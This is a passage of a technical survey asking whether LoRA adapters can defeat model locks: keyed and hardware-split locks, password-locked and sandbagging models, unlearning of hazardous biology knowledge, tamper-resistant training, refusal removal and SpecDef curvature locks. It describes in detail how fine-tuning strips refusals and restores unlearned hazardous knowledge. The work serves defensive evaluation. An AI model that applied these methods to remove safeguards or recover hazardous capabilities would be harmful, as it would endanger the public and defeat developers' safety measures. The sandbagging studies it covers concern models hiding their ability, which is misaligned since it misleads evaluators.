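Ahn and colleagues also tested Spectral DeTuning, a 2024 attack by Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen that involves no training on task data. It takes several models made by merging different LoRA adapters into the same base, and searches for a single base matrix from which they all differ by low-rank changes. More adapters ordinarily improve the estimate, but against LoREnc the error in the recovered weights stayed high however many the attacker collected. Two simpler ways of choosing the key failed to stop the attack. LoREnc likely resists it because the files available to the attacker all lack roughly the same component, L, so comparing them recovers the damaged base. This is good evidence that an attacker can't recover L by pooling protected adapters, but it has little bearing on whether an attacker could learn a substitute for L from data.

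### Locks that depend on the input

Other keyed locks keep the secret out of the weights and make the network perform badly on ordinary inputs. An early example, *ModelLock* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2024), used an image-editing model to alter 95% of a training set according to a secret text prompt, such as a request for an oil-pastel style. It kept the correct labels on the edited images and gave the other 5% a false label. Average accuracy on unedited images fell from 93.94% to 5.72%, and applying the secret edit to the test images restored it to 92.28%.

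Gao and colleagues tested attackers who tried to find the prompt. On a dataset of pet photographs, guessed prompts gave an average accuracy of 62.82%, but only 6.46% when the owner had customised the image editor with a LoRA adapter that the attacker didn't have. Prompts that GPT-4V inferred from ten leaked training images did better, at 68.48% without the custom adapter and 37.19% with it. Gao and colleagues argued that fine-tuning wouldn't easily recover the model without the private data, but they didn't test this. They also didn't test an attack on classifiers that needs no training. The false label was an extra class added for the purpose, so an attacker could ignore that output and take the class with the next-highest score.

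Sutton and colleagues' method can be installed without training. They place a detector neuron with random weights in an early layer and optimise a small image patch to activate it strongly. Ordinary images almost never activate it strongly, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to most of the data. They also add a disruptor elsewhere in the network that spoils the output unless the detector sends it a strong signal. The unlocked models performed close to the originals on image classification and object detection.

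In their supplement, Sutton and colleagues argue that the lock survives fine-tuning. They prove that ordinary images will still rarely activate the detector if fine-tuning changes its response by at most a small amount, and their experiments show that the detector persists. However, a thief wants good outputs without the patch, which doesn't require removing or activating the detector. The supplement doesn't report a locked model's accuracy after an attempt to get such outputs, with or without a fresh-model control.

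An attack on the simplest form of the lock might need very few parameters. In the version tested on ResNet50, the disruptor replaces the final layer's bias, so every image without the patch gets the same wrong offset added to its class scores. Sutton and colleagues point out that an attacker can't calculate the original bias without the unlocking signal. But bias-only tuning could estimate a working one from labelled images, and would need to learn only a thousand numbers for ImageNet's thousand classes. Sutton and colleagues present the single disruptor as a basic example and recommend using several disguised ones in different places, which would be harder to repair.

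*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models and uses LoRA to build the lock. The adapter learns to answer prompts that begin with a key and to output a fixed blocking message for all others. Software running alongside the model also scrambles its final activations unless the key is present. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model locked this way had a perplexity of 31 with the key and more than a million without it.

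Most of this protection disappears if the attacker has the weight files, because the scrambling happens in the serving software. Khan assumes that nobody can bypass that software and that the attacker can only send prompts. Someone who ran the weights without the software would face only the model's trained blocking behavior, which resembles that of the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues. Khan's paper doesn't test a fine-tuning attack on this behavior.

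The public base model also serves as a control. On a sample of about 20 arithmetic problems, the original Llama model got 94.4% right and the authorised version got 66.7%, so a thief who wanted a model for arithmetic would do better to download Llama. The authorised version scored much higher on summarisation, however (0.257 against 0.059 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries).

### Models split between secure hardware and a GPU

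A trusted execution environment (TEE) is part of a processor that hides its code and data even from the device's owner. Running a whole model inside one would make most of these locks unnecessary, but *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* explains that limits on memory and speed make this impractical for large language models. In *LoRO*, Xiong, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that fully shielded inference has 112 times the normal latency, compared with 1.49 times for their own partial scheme.

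Even a small key can take too much secure memory. Wang and colleagues say an application typically has about 10 megabytes of it. AdaLoc's key is 5% of the model's weights. For a ResNet-152, which has about 60 million weights, that takes 6 megabytes at two bytes per weight. For a 7-billion-parameter language model, it would take 700 megabytes.

Developers therefore split the work. The TEE stores the secrets and does the light calculations, while an ordinary GPU multiplies by weights that the device's owner can read. In one common design, the secrets are LoRA adapters fine-tuned on private data. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to make this design faster. A thief who trains a replacement adapter on a public base model is repeating the fresh-model control, and the result depends entirely on how good the thief's data is.

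Other designs disguise the exposed weights. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) warn in *CoreGuard* that attackers who can't extract all of a model's weights may still fine-tune it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes their concern as "foundational capability stealing", in which someone uses a stolen language model as the base for their own tasks. The appropriate comparison is with an equally good public model fine-tuned on the attacker's task.

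The closest these papers come to a fresh-model control is a black-box benchmark, which is the performance an attacker can reach by training another model on the protected model's answers alone, without its exposed weights. Wang, Dong and colleagues used this benchmark in *Game of Arrows* to judge attacks on models fine-tuned from public ones. Their own attack, ArrowMatch, compares the directions of the exposed weight vectors with those in the public model to work out how the owner shuffled them, then uses the protected model's answers to estimate the vectors' lengths. It broke five widely used schemes, but did little better than the black-box attacker against their proposed replacement, ArrowCloak. The papers on AdaLoc, LoREnc, the trigger patch, K-OTG and ModelLock contain no comparable control for an attack.

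Although ArrowCloak passed that test, the attack in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* defeats it using only the public model and the exposed weights, without training data or the protected model's outputs. The attack estimates and removes the shared mask, then matches the weight vectors to their counterparts in the public model. For three classifiers, the reconstructed models agreed with the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs, and their accuracy was within 1.59 percentage points of the originals'. Since the attacker had no task data, the task knowledge must have come from the protected weights rather than from retraining.

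A higher-rank mask makes the reconstruction worse, but it gives the secure hardware more to store and calculate. On a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, increasing the mask's rank from 64 to 512 reduced the reconstruction's agreement with the original from 95.53% to 48.05%, no better than chance. Even at rank 512, the attack matched 99.98% of the shuffled vectors correctly.

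## Do adapters bring back capabilities that training has suppressed?

To break a keyed lock, an attacker has to replace weights that the owner withheld or disguised. If the owner instead suppressed a capability by further training, the weights that compute it may still be in the model, and then the attacker only has to get the model to use them again.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with an explanation, taken from a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, of why suppressed capabilities can be easy to bring back. Fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" that changes when a model uses its underlying capabilities, and rarely alters the capabilities themselves. A little more fine-tuning on a relevant task brings the suppressed ones back.

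A simplified example shows why a small adapter could be enough. Suppose a model answers well only when the prompt contains a password, and one layer signals the password to later layers by adding a vector u to its output. Suppose also that the layer's input x always has a component of 1 along some direction c, so that cᵀx = 1. If the layer's locked weights are W + E, where E is the owner's change, then the attacker can add the rank-one matrix ucᵀ:

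$$(W+E+uc^{\top})x=(W+E)x+u$$

Later layers now receive the signal on every prompt, so the model behaves as if the password were always present. This adapter has rank 1 regardless of the rank of E, even if the owner changed every weight in the network. Real models may store the signal less neatly, and how much less has to be measured.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the controlled version of this test in 2024. They locked models of about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks, then fine-tuned them on good worked answers without the password. They used full fine-tuning for both steps, so their results don't cover LoRA.

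| Task | Locked model | Level before unlocking | Examples needed | Level after unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Imitates Pythia-1B | Often one | Close to the level with the password |
| Competition mathematics | Deepseek-7B-Math | Imitates Pythia-1B | Often one | Close to the level with the password |
| Explaining errors in code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Imitates Pythia-1B | A few | Well below the level with the password |
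| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Imitates Pythia-7B | A few hundred | Close to the level with the password |

On the first three tasks, training on 512 examples worked little better than training on four. One example can't teach a model to program, so the training must have uncovered an ability the model already had. The exam questions probably took more examples because each answer is a single letter, which carries less information than a page of code and is easier to memorise.

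Training on one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the others. This usually worked even when the researchers had given each branch its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with.

Better examples helped more than extra ones. Locked models trained on answers from Llama-7B, a fairly weak model, did better than Llama-7B but often fell far short of their hidden ability, however many answers they trained on. The shortfall on code errors in the table also came from poor examples. It disappeared when the examples came from the strong model that the locked model imitates when given the password.

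The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct attempts and so needs a way to check them but no examples. It recovered most of the hidden ability on both coding tasks. It did worse in mathematics, where a model imitating Pythia-1B produced too few correct solutions to reward.

Greenblatt and colleagues chose the training length by comparing scores on the test problems. This slightly inflates the attack's measured success, though they compared only three lengths. As a control, they also trained locked models on the weak model's own answers. This should have taught the models nothing, but it raised scores slightly on two of the four tasks, so some of the recovery comes from disturbing the lock rather than from the content of the examples. The effect was much too small to explain the main results.

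Fine-tuning may be an especially shallow way to install a lock. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on a toy task with 18-million-parameter models, training some from the beginning to need the password and locking others by fine-tuning. The models trained from the beginning took two to four times as many examples to unlock, but that was still a small number, and all of them unlocked.

LoRA would probably have worked on these models too. The attacks needed at most a few hundred examples, and LoRA usually does as well as full fine-tuning on small datasets. However, adapters might be harder to train on a locked model than on an ordinary one.

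*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used altered versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to study sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test. Training-based methods recovered hidden abilities, but the paper cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals that emerged during training.

### Locks on internal activations

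A password lock trains only the model's outputs, so the internal computation may hardly change. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested a harder lock based on circuit breaking. This method starts with a password-locked model and also trains its internal activations to differ when the password is missing (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, 2026).

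The harder lock did resist some attacks. On multiple-choice questions, prompting could recover the hidden ability from both kinds of model, while steering, which changes the activations as the model runs, could not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked against the circuit-broken model. *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the necessary access. It focuses mainly on prompting and steering, so it is better evidence that fine-tuning beats those methods than that a LoRA adapter would match full fine-tuning.

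Some of the suppressed ability is available without any training. In the 2026 work on attention heads, supplying the beginning of the model's answer (a "prefill") and letting the model continue partially recovered the hidden capability without worked examples. One would expect this if the lock mainly controls how the model starts to respond.

### Unlearned knowledge

Developers hope that unlearning leaves nothing to uncover. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* by applying eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured the unwanted knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test that uses biology questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They then tried five attacks through the prompt and six "model tampering" attacks, which alter the weights or activations and include LoRA and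 full fine-tuning.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 0.25. The last column shows scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test on which a random model scores 0.1.

| Unlearning method | Installed with LoRA? | WMDP-Bio before attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | Yes | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
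| Erasure of language memory | Yes | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting (circuit breaking) | Yes | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Random misdirection | No | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Random misdirection with latent adversarial training | No | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Representation noising | No | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| PullBack & proJect | No | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | No | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

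Most of these methods appear successful before the attacks. Representation rerouting reduced the model's WMDP-Bio accuracy almost to chance and barely affected its conversational ability. The best attack then restored 91% of the original model's margin over chance. For every method except TAR, attacks restored at least 71% of that margin.

Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps, although four of the runs they list lasted 25 or 50 steps. A single step of full fine-tuning raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The training text in that run was about biology but left out the hazardous material, so it is very unlikely that the model learned the answers from that text.

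LoRA and full fine-tuning didn't always succeed against the same models. For 64 of the 65 versions of the unlearned models, the better of the two matched or beat the best prompt-based attack. Neither method alone did so as reliably, and their success rates were only loosely related. A developer who tests an unlearned model with only one of them could therefore miss a weakness to the other.

The table is also consistent with the earlier argument that adapters can cancel low-rank locks. The three methods installed with LoRA recovered to 0.66 or higher, and the other five to 0.65 or lower. But the methods differ in many other ways, several of the gaps are tiny, and the best attack on a given model may not have used LoRA. Settling this would take an experiment that varied only the rank of the lock.

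### Tamper-resistant training

TAR held up better because its developers designed it to withstand fine-tuning. During training, it repeatedly simulates a few steps of an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the model's weights to make that attack less effective. Only one of Che and colleagues' nine fine-tuning attacks against it raised the score by more than 10 points.

Much of that resistance came with damage to the model. The TAR model scored 0.12 for conversation, barely above random, and its writing was often not fluent. Che and colleagues don't count this as a success, because anyone can make a model hard to misuse by ruining it.

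In an MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) tested TAR against full fine-tuning and parameter-efficient methods, the family that includes LoRA. Models with TAR were more resistant than models with no safeguard, but the same attack could succeed from one initialisation and fail from another. This is a serious weakness because an attacker can try again and keep the best result. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success.

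Most of the newer tests concern refusals instead of missing knowledge. Training a model to refuse harmful requests normally leaves the relevant knowledge intact, so it comes close to putting a pure wrapper around that knowledge. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences. It tuned each attack's settings separately for each model and required the attacked model to keep at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

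This is the most direct comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning, and it found almost no difference. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests, the average after the attack was 0.81 for LoRA and 0.82 for full fine-tuning. For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. In preliminary tests on two larger models, LoRA scored 0.86 on one with 32 billion parameters and 0.93 on one with 70 billion.

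The limit on lost ability matters when interpreting these scores. When Hossain and colleagues removed it and looked only for the highest compliance, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. A model in that state might comply with any request but would be much less useful to an attacker.

A published TAR model again did somewhat better than the others, lowering the worst-case compliance score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. But it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, against 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues trained three models with TAR themselves, TAR lowered average compliance from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and had no effect on the other two.

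Defences can look much more effective against a weak attack than against a strong one. After tuning, a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weakened LoRA attack. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, neither Booster nor a version of TAR brought compliance below 0.82 on any of the three models tested. Hossain and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more compliant, and such a defence might still prevent this kind of accidental damage.

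### Adaptive attacks on newer defences

*One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., May 2026) surveyed 15 defences against malicious fine-tuning and sorted them into two strategies. Some try to stop harmful training from making progress when it starts from the released weights. Others let it succeed but try to make the model lose its general abilities in the process. Both strategies work only near the released weights or along the training path the defender expects, so an attacker who takes another path may avoid them.

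They tested six of the defences on 16 models with a LoRA attack designed with these strategies in mind. The share of harmful responses rose by 20 to 74 percentage points on every model. General ability changed little, by −1.8 to +6.5 points on average, except in one model that started out damaged and improved by 26 points.

The defence developers' own attacks often had much less effect than the adaptive attacks. Against the Vaccine defence on Llama-2-7B, the developers' attack left the rate of harmful responses essentially unchanged, while the adaptive attack raised it by 70 points. Both attacks used LoRA, so the first attack's failure isn't evidence that adapters are too weak. Zloczower and colleagues attribute the difference to adapting the attack to the defence, but their attack also used far more data than several of the earlier ones, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of adaptation.

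Results could again vary greatly between runs. For one defence on Qwen3-8B, the average increase over three runs was 24 points, with a standard deviation of 28.5. All these figures measure the change from the defended model's starting point, so they show that the safeguards gave way, but not how much more work it took to attack a defended model than an undefended one.

Zloczower and colleagues conjecture that an adaptive attacker can unlock any capability still present in a model, and that lasting protection may require removing the capability. They doubt this is practical today, because leaving material out of training or unlearning it can substantially damage the rest of the model. The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* give some reason to be more optimistic about leaving material out of training.

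### Knowledge the model never learned

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, filtering out documents on biology that someone could misuse for some models but not others. Their stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. A less strict filter, which used a second model to check the flagged documents, took less than 1% of the training compute. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

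O'Brien and colleagues attacked these models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the hazardous subject that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted substantially, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not change the filtered models' scores on the hazardous subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. This would be expected if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents the model from acquiring it.

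The filtered models also provide a control that the unlearning experiments lacked, because fine-tuning had to teach them the subject rather than uncover it. If a few dozen steps were enough to teach it, the filtered models would have caught up long before step 10,000. The quick recoveries that Che and colleagues observed therefore probably came mostly from uncovering knowledge the models still had. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models and training text.

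An owner can't apply filtering to a finished model without retraining it from scratch, and filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could often find it. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at this, but none of the defences resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with such passages. The fine-tuning text was less than 0.1% the size of the original training data, so the results don't rule out relearning by an attacker with a much larger budget.

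The published graphs combine two LoRA runs with two full fine-tuning runs, so they don't show whether adapters did worse. Adapters may well have done worse, because 300 million tokens on an unfamiliar subject are much more likely to exceed an adapter's capacity than a few examples of a skill the model already has.

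## Can adapters get past locks that make training unstable?

A lock on retraining applies to any subject, including those the owner didn't think to filter out of the pretraining text. One such lock makes the loss so sensitive to small changes in the weights that the optimiser overshoots. An adapter can get past it only if the loss isn't also this sensitive to the adapter's own parameters.

### Curvature limits the learning rate

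Take a single weight w whose loss is ½Lw². The constant L is the curvature, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta L)\,w$$

At η = 1/L, the weight reaches the minimum in one step. Between 1/L and 2/L, it overshoots but lands closer each time. Above 2/L, it lands further away each time, so training diverges. If L is 100, a learning rate of 0.03 multiplies w by −2 at every step, and after ten steps the weight is 1,024 times as far from the minimum as it started.

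A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, but one learning rate usually has to serve every trainable weight, so the direction with the sharpest curvature limits how large that rate can be. Rosati and colleagues use this limit in their lock, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation). Very small updates have no useful effect, and they observed that many language models fail to learn at rates below about 10⁻⁶. SpecDef is designed to raise the curvature until the largest stable learning rate falls below that floor, so that no stable rate is large enough for the model to learn.

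The same limits apply to LoRA. *Balanced LoRA* (2026) finds that once training is close to a solution, its speed depends on how evenly the loss curves there. The relevant curvature is in the adapter's parameters, and it can differ from the curvature in the model's original weights.

### How SpecDef deforms a matrix

SpecDef starts from the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix, W = UΣVᵀ. It multiplies the k largest singular values by a constant α and inserts a second matrix that divides them by α again. If T is the diagonal matrix with α in its first k places and 1 elsewhere, then for a square, invertible W the two released matrices are

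$$\tilde W = U\,T\Sigma\,V^{\top},\qquad C = U\,T^{-1}U^{\top},\qquad C\tilde W = W$$

Suppose W has singular values 5 and 2, and the owner multiplies only the first by α = 10,000. The deformed matrix W̃ has singular values 50,000 and 2, and the compensating matrix C shrinks the first direction by a factor of 10,000, so together they compute the same function as W. This is a symmetry lock like those discussed earlier, except that it uses an added layer to compensate.

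In most of the language-model tests, Rosati and colleagues enlarged the top 25 singular values in five randomly chosen layers. This method needs no training data, and deforming ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B took less than 15 seconds. Even with α set to a billion, scores on four standard benchmarks changed by at most about one point.

They connect singular values with curvature by proving a lower bound on the largest singular value of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Parts of the Hessian are products of matrices, one of which can be a weight matrix, so enlarging that weight matrix enlarges the Hessian unless the neighbouring factors suppress the enlarged directions. In a check on tiny three-layer networks, raising the middle weight matrix's largest singular value from 1 to 1,000 raised the Hessian's from about 1.5 to 580.

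On a toy classification task, Rosati and colleagues searched for Adam's best learning rate before and after applying SpecDef with α = 100,000. The best rate fell from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷, a factor of 100,000, matching α. Even with the learning rate retuned, accuracy fell from 81% to 65%.

### What the deformation does to an adapter

Freezing a matrix stops the optimiser from changing it, but the backward pass still multiplies by it. For a small three-layer network with a deformed second layer, the gradient for the first layer's weights is

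$$\nabla_{W_1} f = D_1\,\tilde W_2^{\top}C^{\top}D_2\,w_3\,x^{\top}$$

where D₁ and D₂ contain the slopes of the activation functions and w₃ is the output layer. An adapter on the first layer gets its gradients from this expression. *FRoD* (2025), a paper on a different fine-tuning method, writes out the rule for LoRA: the gradient for each of the two thin matrices is the gradient for the full weight matrix multiplied by the other thin matrix. A badly scaled gradient therefore reaches the adapter even when the attacker never trains the matrix responsible.

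But in this arrangement the scaling cancels, because the deformed matrix and its compensator appear side by side and W̃₂ᵀCᵀ equals W₂ᵀ. If both stay frozen, an adapter elsewhere in the network has the same loss, with the same curvature, as it would in the unlocked model. The proof by Rosati and colleagues counts C among the neighbouring factors, and here C suppresses the directions that W̃ enlarged.

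The lock does reach an adapter placed on the compensating matrix. The pair then computes

$$(C+BA)\tilde W x = Wx + BA\,\tilde W x$$

and the adapter's input, W̃x, can be α times too large in the deformed directions. For a squared-error loss, the curvature can grow by as much as α², or a hundred million when α is 10,000. Adam copes better than plain gradient descent, but each step still changes the output about α times too much. An adapter on the deformed matrix has the opposite problem, since C shrinks part of whatever it contributes.

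Full fine-tuning trains all the weights, including the compensating matrices, so it is affected by the enlarged curvature. An adapter attack may avoid that curvature, depending on where the adapters are. The check on tiny networks doesn't test whether it can, because the curvature was measured with the compensating layer included among the variables.

### LoRA on GPT-OSS-20B

Rosati and colleagues tested whether LoRA could remove refusals from GPT-OSS-20B, a large language model. They trained on 6,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions and answers, in batches of six. The adapters had rank 8 and were applied to the up and down projections, two matrices in the MLP block, in three layers spread through the model.

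Every ten steps, the model answered 64 held-out questions and a small classifier estimated what share of the answers were harmful. A run stopped when that share passed 60%, which counted as a successful attack, or when the model's perplexity on WikiText-2 doubled, which counted as divergence. The table gives the average step at which three runs stopped, followed by the average harmful share at that point.

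| Multiplier α | Learning rate 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unlocked baseline) | 580 steps, 61% | 236 steps, 62% | 193 steps, 62% |
| 1,000 | 16 steps, 67%; some runs diverged | 10 steps, 57%; some runs diverged | 10 steps, 26%; all diverged |
| 10,000 | 10 steps, 26%; all diverged | 10 steps, 0%; all diverged | 10 steps, 0%; all diverged |

A small number of steps can therefore mean either a quick success or a quick collapse. Rosati and colleagues conclude that a multiplier of 10,000 reliably caused divergence, and the table clearly shows this, at least for these three learning rates. They also conclude that a multiplier of 1,000 failed to prevent convergence. That is harder to judge because their classifier sometimes labels repetitive or garbled text as harmful, so some of the 67% at the lowest learning rate may come from broken models.

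Still, a weak lock can speed up an attack, because a multiplier too small to cause divergence makes each training step more effective. In a test with full fine-tuning, a Llama model protected by representation noising reached 10% harmfulness after 2,597 steps at the lowest learning rate. After SpecDef was applied with α = 1,000, the model reached 71% in 40 steps, and none of the runs diverged.

The results also don't give a locking factor. No locked run in the table reached the target slowly, so there is no amount of training to divide by the baseline's. A collapsed run sets the attacker back very little, because they can delete the adapter after ten steps and try again with the original weights intact. The obvious next step would be to lower the learning rate, but the lowest one tested on GPT-OSS-20B was 0.0001, and the baseline still reached the target comfortably at that rate.

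It isn't obvious why the adapters diverged. In their general set-up for language models, Rosati and colleagues deform other matrices and leave the up and down projections alone. If they did the same here and froze the compensating matrices, the cancellation described above should have made the locked and unlocked models train identically. Rounding error may have caused the divergence, because enlarging numbers by 10,000 and shrinking them again loses digits when the computer stores only a few. They report that quantisation, which stores weights with even fewer digits, immediately made the locked models numerically unstable. Or the compensating matrices may have been trainable. Repeating the attack in higher precision, with those matrices explicitly frozen, would help separate the two explanations.

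### Relearning a painting style

Rosati and colleagues tested many more learning rates in an experiment with images. They started with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which an earlier method, ESD, had erased Van Gogh's style. They deformed all 48 query, key and value matrices in the model's cross-attention layers, which connect the text prompt to the image, then trained rank-4 LoRA adapters for 50 epochs on 20 pictures in Van Gogh's style.

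At the standard learning rate of 10⁻⁴, Van Gogh's style came back within ten epochs in the undefended model and in one protected by IMMA, an earlier defence against this kind of fine-tuning. With SpecDef at α = 10,000, the style did not come back in any of the 50 epochs.

To measure this, they compared each model's pictures with 100 reference images and calculated how far the similarity fell below the undefended model's after the same attack. The next table uses similarity scores from DINO, a vision model. Higher percentages mean stronger protection, and zero or below means the attacker recovered the style at least as well as on the undefended model.

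| LoRA learning rate | IMMA | SpecDef, α = 10,000 | SpecDef, α = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | −5.7% | 68.6% | 77.2% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 7.5% | 44.1% | 77.2% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 60.6% | 32.9% | 77.2% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 52.5% | −7.5% | 50.4% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 54.6% | −9.0% | 38.6% |

With α = 10,000, protection disappears at the two lowest learning rates. IMMA shows the reverse pattern, probably because a model ordinarily learns nothing in 50 epochs at such low rates. If the undefended model in the comparison was always trained at the standard rate, which would explain IMMA's figures, then SpecDef lowered the usable learning rates by a factor of a hundred or more rather than eliminating them, and an attacker who tried lower rates would find them.

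With a larger multiplier of a billion, the attack failed at every rate tested, and all the generated pictures were black. Rosati and colleagues count such a collapse as a successful defence because an attacker wants a working model. That is a fair way to judge whether an attack succeeded, but Stable Diffusion also tends to produce black pictures when its calculations overflow, so the cause may be overflow more than a failure of optimisation. If so, an attacker might fix it by using higher-precision numbers, which take more memory.

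The number of matrices deformed mattered as much as the multiplier. With α = 10,000, deforming one or five matrices gave little or no protection by the same score, while deforming 25 gave 51%. In a parallel test on a model trained to avoid nudity, the undefended model averaged 311 nudity detections after a LoRA attack. Deforming all 48 matrices with α = 10,000 reduced this to zero, but deforming five with α = 100 left an average of 420, and results varied widely between runs.

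### What an informed attacker can do

Rosati and colleagues also tried optimisers that take curvature into account. Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon all failed to defeat SpecDef on an unlearned Llama model at high multipliers. Muon did best. With α = 1,000, it reached the target in an average of 140 steps at its highest learning rate, compared with 316 without the lock, but every run diverged once α reached 100,000. This is good evidence that changing the optimiser alone isn't enough.

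Changing the architecture is enough, and the same paper proves it. An attacker can spread a large singular value over several matrices, each with a much smaller one. If M is the largest singular value in a network of n layers, adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers reduces it to

$$M^{1/k}$$

So if M is a million, doubling the number of layers can reduce it to 1,000, and tripling the number can reduce it to 100. As k increases, the attacker's model grows linearly, but the multiplier the owner needs to keep up grows exponentially.

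Experiments support this. When only one layer of a Llama model was deformed, one extra layer restored training at α = 100,000, two at a million and three at a billion. Restoring training took more resources when every layer was deformed. For a language model with 360 million weights, Rosati and colleagues had to enlarge the locked model about fourfold to undo a multiplier of 100,000 and about tenfold for ten million. The tenfold enlargement raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, which is noticeable but hardly prohibitive for a model of that size.

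They argue that the result applies well beyond SpecDef. If the data are bounded and the activation functions don't amplify small changes, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit, and an attacker can always spread out their singular values again. They therefore rule out convergence-rate control as a defense against determined attackers, though not as a way to prevent accidents.

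For SpecDef itself, even a linear estimate of the attacker's work is too high. No activation function separates the deformed matrix from its compensator, so anyone who recognises the pair can merge them and get the original matrix back. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did not try to hide the pair because their more general attack would still apply if they had. Merging the matrices unlocks the model, so LoRA then needs no special settings.

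A lock that is easy to reverse could still have some legal value. In the 2025 workshop abstract that introduced the idea, Rosati and colleagues compare training locks to digital rights management, the copy protection on films and software, and discuss laws against circumventing it. Such laws might deter a company from removing a lock, but they would be less likely to deter an anonymous attacker who shares an adapter online.

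SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future versions might raise the curvature only for particular kinds of training data. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) cites a follow-up from the same group on "distribution-specific curvature control", so they seem to have pursued the idea.

### Private Mask Pre-Training

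When a lock's secret lies in how the model was trained, there is no compensating layer to merge. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) proposes Private Mask Pre-Training (PMP), which trains only a secret subset of a model's weights and then releases all the weights.

PMP begins with a short warm-up of 500 steps. At each step it ranks the weights by the size of their gradients and selects the top 70%. Once this selection has stayed almost the same for five steps in a row, the owner fixes it as the mask. Pretraining then updates only the weights in the mask. The other 30% keep their initial values, though the model still uses them in every forward pass.

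Someone who fine-tunes the released model without the mask will normally change both groups of weights. Wang and colleagues argue that this destabilises training, because the loss is flat in the directions that pretraining explored and steep in the others. LoRA should have the same problem, since its update, the product BA, generally changes every entry of a matrix. A low rank limits the pattern of the changes but doesn't keep them inside the mask.

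The theoretical case for this is weak. Wang and colleagues state that a small enough training step without the mask raises the pretraining loss on average. But the frozen weights never reached a minimum, so the loss can still slope in their directions. For a very small step, that slope matters more than the curvature, and they note in their proof that it could raise or lower the loss. They also define the gain from fine-tuning as an improvement in pretraining loss, whereas an attacker cares about performance on the new task.

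The experiments are more useful because they compare locked and unlocked models under both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues pretrained each pair of models identically except for the mask, then fine-tuned them on GLUE, a set of language tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. The table averages the nine columns of validation scores they report, all of which are accuracies or have been converted to something similar. The differences are calculated before rounding.

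| Model | Training on GLUE | Unlocked | With PMP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | None | 38.4 | 42.2 | +3.8 |
| TinyLlama | LoRA | 66.4 | 58.8 | −7.6 |
| TinyLlama | Full fine-tuning | 68.6 | 59.6 | −9.1 |
| GPT-2 | None | 42.1 | 42.0 | −0.2 |
| GPT-2 | LoRA | 54.0 | 47.0 | −6.9 |
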